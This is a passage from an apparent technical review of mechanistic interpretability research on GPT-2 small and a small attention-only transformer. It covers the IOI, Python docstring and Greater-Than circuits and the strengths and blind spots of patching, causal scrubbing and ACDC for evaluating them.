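With two mentions, the model still makes the right name about eight times as probable as the wrong one. The original circuit does better than the model, and with three mentions its logit difference is more than twice the model's. A circuit that carried out the three-step algorithm should have failed on both variants.

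The circuit succeeds because of how researchers evaluate it. Its definition includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second mention of the subject (S2). The evaluation knocks out these heads at every other position by replacing their outputs with averages, which removes the signal that "Mary" has repeated. The circuit can then detect only the repeat of "John", so it suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking and stress that it is a by-product of the knockouts, not how the full model solves the task. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary".

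To see what the full model does, they restored the connections that run from the later mentions of "Mary" into the duplicate token and previous token heads. This added 10 connections for two mentions and 20 for three, on top of the original 110. They also repeated the path patching across the whole model and found no important new heads, so the extended circuits use the same 26 heads as the original.

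The restored connections lower the logit difference because they let the circuit also detect and partly suppress the right name. With three mentions, this brings the circuit much closer to the model. With two, the improvement is slight, since the original circuit's logit difference was 0.60 too high and the extended circuit's is 0.50 too low. The evidence is therefore stronger for the reuse of the heads than for the way they interact in the extended circuit.

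This leaves open how the model chooses between two repeated names. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which would explain why the model usually chooses "Mary", but not why these heads attend more to "John".

Name order also matters. With two mentions of each name, the model's logit difference is 2.83 when the right name comes first in the sentence and 1.20 when the subject does. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to previous token head 2.2, which attends about twice as strongly to whichever name comes first (0.57 against 0.26). They base this on the head's attention pattern and its measured effects. The direction of the effect is puzzling because, in the original explanation, previous token heads help the induction heads detect a repeated name, which leads the model to suppress it. Extra attention to "Mary" when she comes first should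 then make the model suppress "Mary" more, yet the model does better on those prompts.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found that name order also matters on ordinary prompts. Its method traces a separate circuit for each prompt by finding which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, and the heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the clusters followed small changes in wording instead. Inferring an algorithm from averages over all the prompts can hide these differences.

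### Detecting a repeat without suppressing it

A repeated name sometimes causes little suppression. *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't* (August 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats a name inside a place name. It compares prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with the same prompts about "Cedar Park", using 8 templates and 16 pairs of names.

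Across the 128 matched pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. In Wang's test, an extra sentence about Mary lowered the logit difference by 2.3.

The duplicate token heads detected the repeat. From the "Mary" in "Mary Park", they attended to the earlier "Mary" with an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57, compared with almost zero from "Cedar". But the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". Two of them shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary" but still attended more to "John" on average.

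Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it strongly; the S-inhibition heads must also attend to the repeat. Wang's team had not explained why these heads attend to the second mention of the subject, and on these prompts whether they do so seems to determine the answer. The heads may attend more to names that are the subject of a clause, as "Mary" is in "Mary had a good day" but not in "Mary Park". The experiment can't establish this, because it involved no patching and its templates differ from Wang's in other ways.

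### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far each needed someone to think of a revealing prompt. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a more systematic test, which derives its interventions from the explanation itself:

1. State the hypothesis as a graph of simple steps, and specify which part of the model carries out each step.
2. Working backwards from the output, replace each important activation with one from another input for which the hypothesis assigns that step the same value.
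3. Replace everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from randomly chosen inputs.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

If the duplicate token heads pass on only the position where the repeated name first appeared, their output on the usual sentence about Mary and John should be interchangeable with their output on the same sentence about Anna and Tom, with Tom as the giver. If swapping the outputs lowers performance, the heads must also be passing on something else.

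The method uses activations from random real inputs instead of an average, because an average removes the normal variation in a component's output and may put the model in a state that no actual prompt produces. Random replacement keeps the usual range of outputs and breaks only their connection with the current prompt.

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study, applied a simple version to the circuit. Everything on the circuit's paths received the original prompt, and everything else received a prompt from the same template with random names. This tests whether the circuit has the right connections, but not whether each head computes what the team said it does.

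When he let information pass freely through the MLP layers, as the original study had, the circuit kept 50% of the model's logit difference. In a stricter version, which preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, it kept 22%. Both figures are far below the 87% in the original study. Results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points, but with 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is only about 6 points.

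Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. Random replacements do more damage than averages on this task, and causal scrubbing tests paths rather than whole heads. In the original faithfulness test, a name mover could read an induction head's correct output directly, even though, in the explanation, that information passes through the S-inhibition heads. Causal scrubbing blocks such shortcuts. He concluded that the explanation was "not as good as I thought", but that the results were not bad enough to seriously question the study's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, and that many other paths matter too.

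It is unclear what score would count as good. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the IOI study and Redwood Research's method, later called the IOI results "mediocre". A few months after the method was published, one of its authors said they were confused about how to interpret such percentages. A low score can at least guide revisions. In a two-layer model, the usual account of induction heads recovered 35% of performance, and adding the omitted paths raised this to 86%.

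Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in its data. In the original IOI prompts, the repeated name is always the subject of the last clause, so swapping activations among those prompts can't show whether the model uses the repetition or the name's role as subject. Testing this requires new prompts, such as the ones that repeat both names.

### The model's own mistakes

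Variengien suspected that the variation between prompts arose because different names triggered different structures inside the model. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024), the blogger ronakrm tested how much the names matter by running GPT-2 small on every prompt that the original names, places and objects can produce when the subject comes first. The model preferred the wrong name on 1.348% of about nine million prompts, or about 125,000.

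Many of the failures involve a subject called Lisa. When the other person is Katie, the average logit difference is 0.02, so the model barely distinguishes between the two names. The difference is also low when the other person is Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay (0.20 to 0.28), compared with about 1.82 for Lisa paired with other names. The three-step algorithm treats all names alike, so it can't explain this. The larger GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large failed on only 0.044% and 0.064% of the prompts, with no obvious pattern.

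The object being given matters too, although the algorithm ignores it. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for prompts on which the circuit's predictions differed most from the model's. These prompts often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The paper suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts.

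Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, traced both kinds of influence. When they used averages as replacements, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's mistakes, the circuit gave the right answer. High average faithfulness had hidden this disagreement because the model makes so few mistakes.

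They then searched for missing heads that would reproduce the model's mistakes without changing the correct answers, and added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit. They tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The additions raised the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered agreement on the other prompts by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes, and simply biasing the original circuit towards the subject reproduced 20.4%.

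The added heads reproduced 137 mistakes, and most of them passed through heads already in the circuit. When the researchers inserted the changed signal from the S-inhibition heads into the original circuit's name movers, the circuit made the same mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. The object was often responsible, since replacing the information that the added heads read from it with information from "snack" restored the right answer on 107 prompts. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed removed 68 of those corrections. It is still unknown which properties of the objects have this effect.

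Some mistakes arose through the name movers' keys. Wang's team had set the keys aside because the key for "Mary" can't contain information about a later repeat. That argument is sound, but the key can still affect how easily the name movers retrieve a particular name. Restoring five first-layer heads at the right name's position changed that name's key, and inserting the changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. In one example, the model wrongly chose Vanessa over Katie.

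The roles of the individual heads held up well in these tests. Even when the model is wrong, the name movers copy the name they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads influence which name that is. The three-step algorithm held up less well. It summarizes the model's answers well when one name repeats, but the model doesn't simply remove repeated names. It suppresses each one to a degree that depends on where the S-inhibition heads attend, and name order, the object and the names themselves can all change the outcome. Because the S-inhibition heads can suppress either name, Nainani and colleagues drop the "S" for "subject" and call them inhibition heads.

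## Python docstrings in a four-layer model

Heimersheim and Janiak also worked by hand in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (2023), but on a much smaller model than GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues later ran their edge-pruning algorithm, ACDC, on the same prompts, so this circuit has both a manual explanation and an ACDC graph. The two projects were not fully independent, since Stefan Heimersheim worked on both.

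The model has four layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Neel Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens of ordinary text and Python code, as one of a set of toy language models. To find a behaviour worth studying, Heimersheim and Janiak looked through the code for passages that this model predicted much better than a similar three-layer model did.

The circuit needs only three layers, yet a three-layer attention-only model failed at the task. "A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer" attributes this failure to coincidence, because three-layer models with MLP layers could do the task. Nanda suggested that the original three-layer model may have had too little training data or capacity.

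### Three algorithms for one task

A docstring is a description that programmers write beneath the first line of a Python function. In one common format, each argument of the function gets its own line, starting with ":param", in the same order as in the definition:

```
def f(self, state, size, shape, option):
    """brief sample text
    :param state: two words
    :param size: two words
    :param
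```

The next word should be "shape". In the test prompts, the names and descriptions are random words, so their meaning doesn't help the model predict the next name. The model predicts the right name about 75% of the time.

Heimersheim and Janiak listed three algorithms that would give this answer. They then altered the prompts by adding more names to the definition, so that the algorithms disagreed. For example, the definition might become "files, obj, state, size, shape, option", with the docstring unchanged:

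| Algorithm | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring induction: find the last documented name in the definition and predict the one after it | shape | shape |
| Line number: on the third ":param" line, predict the third argument | shape | state |
| Inhibition: rule out names that have already occurred twice, and prefer earlier ones among the rest | shape | files |

The researchers were "quite certain" that the model implements at least the first two methods to some degree. They did not investigate why it would have both, but a brief check suggested that the line-number method was less robust. They chose to study docstring induction, the only one of the three that gives "shape" on the altered prompt.

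The model's accuracy falls to 56% on the altered prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak attribute the drop to the prompts being strange and their answers less clear. Another likely cause is that the model still uses the line-number method, which now favours a wrong name.

Listing the algorithms was an important step that a discovery tool would not have taken. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises the usual methods for assuming that a model performs each task with a single mechanism. These methods take one dataset and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles all the examples the same way. Such a method could have returned a circuit that mixed two algorithms if it had been run on the original docstring prompts. ACDC was run on the altered prompts, so it benefited from a choice people had already made.

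### Three corruptions

To trace the algorithm, Heimersheim and Janiak corrupted the prompts in three ways. Each corruption replaced some argument names with random words and left the rest of the text intact:

- the right answer, "shape", in the definition;
- the other relevant names, "state" and "size", in the definition;
- the same two names in the docstring.

They then inserted activations from the corrupted prompt into a run on the uncorrupted one, averaging over 50 prompts. They did this first for the residual stream at each layer and position, to see where the changed information was, and then for each head at each position, to see which heads had moved it.

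They measured the logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the wrong names, which they recalculated for every run. This metric is positive only when the right name has the highest logit of all the names, a stricter standard than the two-name comparison in the IOI task. The metric averaged 0.5 on the altered prompts.

Patching the residual stream showed where the model depended most on each piece of information:

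| Corrupted names | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shape" in the definition | "shape" | "shape" | "shape" | final "param" |
| "state" and "size" in the definition | "size" | comma after "size" | "shape" | final "param" |
| "state" and "size" in the docstring | "size" | final "param" | final "param" | final "param" |

The first row shows that the answer stays at its original position until layer 3, where it is copied to the end of the prompt. Patching individual heads identified 3.0 and 3.6 as responsible. From the final "param", both attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to "shape" as to the others. The authors called them argument movers and compared them to the name movers in the IOI circuit.

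The second corruption shows how the model records the order of the arguments. Replacing "state" had only a small effect, so the model relies mainly on "size", the name just before the answer. Head 1.4 moves information about "size" one token to the right, to the comma, and head 2.0 then moves it from the comma to "shape". Their attention patterns match these moves, since 1.4 attends from the comma to "size" and 2.0 attends from "shape" to the comma. The authors called them fuzzy previous token heads because they spread their attention over the last few tokens, sometimes including the current one.

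On the third corruption, "state" had no effect. Head 1.4 also moves information about the docstring's "size" to the final "param" in layer 1. Here it acts as an induction head, attending from the final "param" to "size", the word that followed the previous "param".

An induction head needs an earlier head to record, at "size", that the preceding token was "param". The three corruptions couldn't reveal that earlier head because they all leave "param" unchanged. Heimersheim and Janiak ran a quick extra experiment in which they replaced the second "param", and looked through the attention patterns in layer 0. Head 0.2 seemed to fit, but they were less confident about it than about the other heads.

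Put together, the explanation runs as follows:

1. In the definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 pass information about "size" along to "shape", so the position of "shape" now carries a record of the name before it.
2. At the final "param", head 1.4 retrieves "size" from the previous line of the docstring.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the retrieved "size" to find the position that carries the matching record, and copy the name there, "shape".

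The patching experiments directly support the claim that information moves in these steps. The claim that the argument movers compare the two copies of "size" is partly an inference. The researchers showed that these heads' outputs depend on both copies, but they used the heads' behavior to infer which connections feed the queries, keys and values.

### A head with two jobs

Head 1.4 might have been an induction head in both places and attended to the previous token only as a side effect. To test this, Heimersheim and Janiak built short prompts consisting of a start token, a special token, three different words, and the special token again. From the last token, a pure induction head would attend to the first of the three words, because it follows the earlier copy of the special token, while a pure previous token head would attend to the third.

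Head 1.4's behavior depended on the special token. It behaved like an induction head when the token was "param" or a new line followed by six spaces, which plays a similar role in another docstring format. When the token was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma and a few tokens before it. An equals sign gave a similar pattern, with less attention to the current token. With most other words, such as "lemon", the head attended only to the start token, which the authors interpret as the head being inactive.

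Even the current token doesn't fully determine the behaviour. When an equals sign replaces the third word, a final comma produces the induction pattern instead. The authors thought this helped with default values, as in "size=None, files". The token before that comma is "None", so a previous token head would pick up the value instead of the argument's name. An induction head would attend to the word after the previous comma, which is "size". The authors suspected other heads were supplying this context, but had not worked out how.

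The experiment therefore shows when head 1.4 switches between its jobs, but not how. It also shows why a single label for a head can mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a similar problem with a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a previous token head. On 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

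### How head 1.4 finds the most recent line

Both documented names, "state" and "size", follow a "param". A simple induction head at the final "param" should therefore attend to them equally, but head 1.4 attends much more to "size", the more recent one.

The model's positional embeddings, which are vectors that mark each token's place in the text, seem to explain little of head 1.4's attention. Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the two names' positional embeddings in the input to head 1.4, and the head's attention barely changed. Swapping the embeddings for the whole line, or allowing for positional information that layer 0 heads might have passed on, gave similar results.

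The other possible source is the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Head 0.4 gives nearly the same match score to all of these tokens. If the scores were exactly equal, a head at position i would give each token a weight of 1/i, which is 0.05 at position 20 and 0.04 at position 25. The head's output would then depend on its position even though it doesn't use positional embeddings. Nanda had seen something similar in a model trained without them.

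To test whether head 1.4 uses this signal, the authors compared its attention in an ordinary run with its attention in three altered runs: one with the two names' positional embeddings swapped, one with head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names swapped, and one with both swaps. Swapping head 0.4's patterns reversed head 1.4's preference, so it attended more to "state". Swapping the embeddings made little difference. The result of swapping head 0.4's patterns is some of the strongest evidence in the study, because the swap changes the proposed signal directly and has the predicted effect on a specific later head.

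Other work supports the idea that a causal mask can convey position. Without a mask or positional encodings, attention does not depend on the order of the earlier tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) describes how the mask removes this symmetry. But the mask may not fully replace positional encodings. In experiments in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with only the mask could learn a bias toward the start of a sequence but not toward other positions.

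Head 0.4's task is easier because it only involves distinguishing an earlier line from a later one, but a 1/i signal fades quickly. The difference between positions 20 and 25 is 0.01, while between positions 100 and 105 it is only about 0.0005. A natural further test would be to check whether head 1.4 still attends most to the most recent line in a long docstring.

### Supporting heads

Head 0.5 mattered in most of the patching experiments, changing the logit difference by up to 1.1. It looks like a duplicate token head, since it attends to earlier copies of the current token. But forcing it to attend only to the current token, throughout the prompt, reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1. Its main role is therefore to transform the representation of the current token, and the search for duplicates contributes little, so naming the head from its attention pattern alone would have been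 misleading.

Head 1.2 is also a duplicate token head, and seems to help the argument movers avoid copying a name that the docstring has already used. The argument movers attend slightly to one such name, "size", in the docstring. Varying head 1.2's attention at that position showed that only the share going to the start token affected performance, and that the argument movers' attention to "size" changed with it. In the docstring, head 1.2 can attend to an earlier copy of the name as well as the current one, so less of its attention goes to the start token. This could be how the argument movers distinguish the docstring from the definition. The effect is small, however. Corrupting head 1.2's output at the docstring names changes the logit difference by only −0.12.

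### Testing the eight heads

The final list has eight heads: the argument movers (3.0 and 3.6), the two fuzzy previous token heads (1.4 and 2.0), and four that support them (0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2). To test it, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from corrupted prompts, and measured how often the model still ranked the right name first:

| Heads left intact | Accuracy |
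|---|---|
| Chance | 17% |
| The eight heads | 42% |
| The eight heads and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight heads and 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All heads (the full model) | 56% |
| All heads except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads keep about 64% of the model's margin over chance. The paper's summary gives a more cautious estimate, that they recover up to half of the model's performance.

Adding three heads raises accuracy to slightly above the full model's but doesn't improve the explanation. The authors thought head 1.0 might be another fuzzy previous token head, did not understand head 0.1, and knew only that head 2.3 attends about equally to every name in the definition. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 also seemed to matter only when most of the model was disabled. The last row shows that heads 0.0 and 2.2 lower the full model's accuracy, so a circuit that omits them can match the model while also missing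 useful parts. This is another reason not to treat 58% as a complete recovery.

This test checks the list of heads but not their proposed roles or connections, because it leaves every connection among the eight heads in place and lets each head operate at every position. Heimersheim and Janiak recommended testing the individual connections and applying causal scrubbing, but had done neither.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test in several forms, and the score again depended heavily on the method. When they kept only the specified connections, the circuit did much better if they replaced everything else with averages than if they used activations from corrupted prompts. They conclude that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit more after the test with averages and much less after the one with corrupted prompts. Restricting each head to the positions in the explanation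 also gave low scores, which suggests that the heads contribute significantly at positions the explanation leaves out. For example, a head might store information at a filler word for a later head to use.

### The same circuit from ACDC

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the altered prompts, along with corrupted versions that randomised the names in both the definition and the docstring. With KL divergence as the measure and a threshold of 0.095, ACDC kept 34 of the model's 1,377 edges. For comparison, they turned the hand-made explanation into a graph of 37 edges. The researchers who made that explanation had described these connections but lacked the software to test them.

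The two graphs are very similar. ACDC recovered five heads from the original list: 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. It also found head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added only to improve accuracy, and showed for the first time how that head connects to the rest of the circuit. The head's function remained unknown. ACDC omitted heads 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, though 1.2 appeared in the larger graphs it produced at other settings.

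Similarity to the hand-made graph turned out to be a poor guide to performance:

| Graph | Edges | Mean logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| ACDC, small graph | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| Drawn by hand | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC, using logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, lower KL threshold | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| The eight heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |

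Both small graphs have a negative logit difference, so on average they give some wrong name a higher score than the right one. They may capture the main route the information takes, but neither is enough to perform the task. The missing performance probably comes from many minor mechanisms, since Heimersheim and Janiak had noticed a large number that each helped a little.

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by how well it separated the edges in each hand-made circuit from all other edges across a range of thresholds. A perfect score is 1. ACDC scored 0.982 on the docstring task, 0.869 on the IOI task and 0.853 on the Greater-Than task. Its highest score was therefore for reproducing a hand-made circuit that usually gets the task wrong, at least when researchers test it edge by edge.

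The algorithm's contribution is clearer in the larger graphs. The 98-edge graph has 79% fewer edges than the eight heads with all their connections, yet performs better on both measures. Choosing those edges by hand would have required a huge number of patching experiments. But no one has explained what all 98 edges do, and the graph that has been explained performs badly.

The table also shows that test results can depend heavily on keeping extra connections. The eight heads do better with all 464 edges than the hand-drawn graph does with 37, although the explanation doesn't mention most of the extra edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured a similar effect in Pythia models. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

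### What merging positions hides

ACDC's graph has a single node for each head's output, covering every position in the prompt. Head 1.4 therefore appears once, and the graph does not show that it does one job at the comma and another at the final "param". Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that none of their graphs for this task could have revealed the two functions. The method can keep positions separate, but they merged the positions to save computing time because the prompts are long.

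Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that merging positions can also distort which edges gradient-based methods choose. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can get a total score near zero, so the algorithm discards it. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the IOI task, allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Rankings made with the same method from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%.

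Their alternative gives each edge a separate score at each position, and also scores the connections through which a head reads from other positions. On the Greater-Than task, it found circuits about as faithful with orders of magnitude fewer edges. When prompts differ in length, a language model can divide the text into labelled parts, such as "subject", so the method can combine scores for parts with the same role.

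Such a graph could show head 1.4 twice, once at the comma and once at the final "param". An analyst would still need something like the special-token experiment to learn that the head attends to the previous token at one position and matches a repeated pattern at the other.

### Heads that patching cannot detect

The two studies disagree about heads 0.2 and 0.4. Heimersheim and Janiak call them "essential parts of the circuit" that don't show up in their patching experiments. Conmy and colleagues call them "not actually relevant under the docstring distribution" and left them out of the 37-edge graph, so missing them didn't lower ACDC's score.

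Both descriptions follow from how patching works. Swapping a head's output has an effect only if that output differs between the two prompts. Head 0.2 records that the token before "size" was "param", and all the corrupted prompts keep "param" in the same place. Head 0.4 conveys each name's position in the text, which doesn't change either. Swapping in identical information has no effect, however much the model depends on it.

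The eight-head circuit's 42% accuracy therefore doesn't support including these two heads, because the score should be almost the same without them. The evidence for head 0.4 is the attention-swapping experiment, and the evidence for head 0.2 is its attention pattern and the quick test that replaced "param". At one point the authors replaced "param" with "arg", which seemed equivalent, and were misled because the model treats "param" specially.

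The heads belong in the circuit if it is meant to explain how the model completes docstrings at all, because head 1.4 could not find the right line without them. If the circuit is only meant to explain how the model chooses among the names, given a docstring in a fixed format, the heads are part of the unchanging background.

Miller and colleagues make the same point with a tiny transformer compiled from code, so its algorithm is known exactly. One of its edges carries only positional information. Replacing activations with zeros destroys that information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit, but replacing them with activations from another input preserves it, so the edge doesn't count. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same type of replacement as the discovery algorithms, all three algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

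Replacing activations with zeros gave much worse results for docstrings. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC this way, at the threshold that had produced the 98-edge graph, it returned 177 edges with a logit difference of about −2.9.

A more targeted solution is to corrupt the constant information too. Conmy and colleagues did this for compiled transformers by randomising the positional embeddings in the corrupted inputs. Without that change, ACDC missed every component that depended only on position. The same change would probably not have revealed head 0.4, because its signal comes from the causal mask and hardly depends on the embeddings. Detecting it would take corrupted prompts that place the names at different distances from the start of the text, for example by opening the docstring with a longer description.

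## Year comparison and gendered pronouns: circuits that run through MLP layers

The docstring model has no MLP layers, and the IOI study kept all of GPT-2 small's MLP layers active without explaining them. In both studies, analysts usually got their first clue to a head's role from its attention pattern. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so it has no attention pattern, and analysts need another way to form a hypothesis about it.

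Knowing that an MLP layer belongs to a circuit doesn't help much in explaining how a model performs a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits that several models use for different tasks. MLP layers make up the vast majority of the components that two circuits share, while attention heads appear mainly in the parts specific to one task. Two 2023 studies of GPT-2 small nevertheless analyzed circuits that depend heavily on MLP layers, one for comparing years and the other for choosing between "he" and "she".

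### Tracing the start year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, worked out the Greater-Than circuit that later served as a reference for ACDC. They used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", built from 120 nouns that can have a duration. They left out years that are a single token in GPT-2 small, such as 1700, because the token "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text.

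Over 10,000 sentences, the model gave valid endings 81.7 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones. Probabilities rise sharply after the start year and fall again about 15 to 20 years after it. The team attributes the fall to how long wars and dynasties usually last.

To find the components responsible, the team used path patching, but treated MLP layers as components in their own right. (In the IOI study, an effect that passed through an MLP layer had counted as direct.) The replacement activations came from the same sentences with a start year ending in 01, as in the ACDC runs on this task. Working back from the output, the team found that:

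- MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 had the largest direct effects on the output, along with head 9.1;
- MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLP layers before it, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9;
- MLP 9 relied on MLP 8 and head 9.1;
- MLP 8 relied on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the start year, which the MLP layers at the final position can't access directly.

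When the circuit received the real sentence and the rest of the model received the version ending in 01, the probability difference was 72.7%, or 89% of the full model's. With the inputs swapped, it was −36.6%, so the model preferred invalid years. The team also extended the circuit back to the input by adding MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, which process the start year at its own position. The extended circuit scored 71.5%, but its early MLP layers have no specific role in the explanation.

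### Reading an MLP layer's output as token scores

Analysts can take the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores and apply it to the output of a single component, a technique called the logit lens. Hanna and colleagues did this for each start year and plotted the scores of all two-digit endings in a grid, with start years down the side and endings along the top. A component that favours years after the start year should show a step in each row, and the step should move right as the start year increases.

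The grid for the attention heads showed a diagonal line. Their outputs raised the start year's score more than that of any other token in the vocabulary, so the heads seem to copy the year to the end of the sentence. Copying alone would favour an invalid answer, since the end year must be later than the start year.

The MLP layers showed different patterns. The team also measured how much performance dropped when they patched each layer's direct route to the output, and separately its routes through later MLP layers:

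| Layer | Pattern in the grid | Drop, direct route | Drop, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | Diagonal at the start year, no step | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Raises endings after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | Raises endings after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 endings after the start year | – | None possible |

The two kinds of evidence agree for MLPs 8 and 10. MLP 10 acts mostly on the output, and its logit lens grid shows the comparison clearly. MLP 8 acts mostly through later layers, so its grid shows little about its role. The logit lens converts an MLP's output into token scores even if later components use that output differently, and no one has established what MLP 8 passes to them.

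The logit lens also ignores the rescaling of the residual stream before the final step. To check whether this had affected their results, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct paths to the output and recorded how the logits changed. The patterns were the same, and only their sizes differed.

### Neurons that add up to a cutoff

An MLP layer consists of neurons, 3,072 of them in each layer of GPT-2 small. A neuron computes an activation from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by that activation. Its contribution to the score of ending y after start year s is therefore

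aᵢ(s) × (wᵢ · u_y)

where aᵢ(s) is the neuron's activation, wᵢ is its fixed output vector, and u_y is the direction that raises the score of y. Only the activation depends on the start year. The neuron can push the endings harder or more gently, but the relative sizes of its pushes never change, so no single neuron can move the cutoff from 32 to 57 when the start year changes.

Several neurons can do this together. In a made-up example, one neuron is active for start years of 20 and above and makes all endings up to 20 less likely, and another is active from 40 and makes all endings up to 40 less likely. A start year of 30 activates only the first neuron, so only endings up to 20 become less likely, while a start year of 50 activates both and extends the effect to endings up to 40. The cutoff follows the start year in coarse steps, and more neurons would make the steps finer.

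Hanna and colleagues found something similar, though less tidy, in MLP 10. When they patched each neuron's direct contribution, most had almost no effect. Of the ten neurons that mattered most, one always favoured later endings, another lowered all endings when the start year was in about the last decade of the century, and a third was inactive for start years from about 10 to 50. Summing the ten gave an imperfect version of the expected grid, and summing the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

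Other MLP computations depend on fewer neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one MLP layer of a Llama model, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output vectors point towards the part of the residual stream that holds the answer to a sum. Disabling all the layer's other neurons lowers performance on addition only from 95% to 86%.

### Comparison or lookup

GPT-2 small could solve the year-comparison task without computing greater-than, though the title of Hanna's paper implies that it does compute it. The task has only 97 possible start years and 100 possible endings, so a table of which endings follow which years would produce the same answers. Hanna's team acknowledges this and suggests that the heads might pass the start year to MLP layers that have memorized which endings come later.

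*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes any MLP layer as a lookup, in which each neuron matches the input against a stored key and retrieves a stored value. Because this description applies to every MLP layer, the architecture doesn't settle the important questions about year comparison, which are whether the entries cover single years or broad ranges and whether the mechanism uses the order of the numbers.

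When Hanna and colleagues reduced the input of MLP 8 to two dimensions, the start years lay in numerical order along a curve. The same was true of the output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, but not of head 7.8, which isn't. However, removing these dimensions barely changed the model's performance. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%. The model represents the years in order, but these experiments don't show that the comparison depends on that order.

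The circuit also works on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences where something "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges such as "$1732 to $17". For a list of increasing years, it recovered 67.8%, rising to 90.3% once the team added MLP 7 and two heads. These results show that the mechanism isn't tied to one sentence, but they are weaker evidence against the model using a lookup table of valid endings. All these prompts have the same two-digit tokens and the same valid endings, so such a table would work for prices too.

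GPT-2 small still predicts larger numbers when the right answer is a smaller one, as when the sentence gives the end year first and asks for the start year, or when the years are BC. It uses the same circuit in these cases, and patching parts of the circuit improves its answers. The circuit could solve "1732 is smaller than 17", but the model uses other components and repeats 32. The circuit also favours larger numbers after short lists of years in random order, where any year would be an acceptable ending. A general ability to compare numbers should be available whenever a sentence calls for it, but this mechanism seems to respond to text that looks like a date range or list.

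Later studies examined the entries using transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the main features in MLP 10 responded to ranges of start years and raised the scores of later endings. A handful of these features recovered most of the layer's performance, while matching them took many more neurons. The features resemble the broad, overlapping rules in the invented example above, rather than a separate entry for each year.

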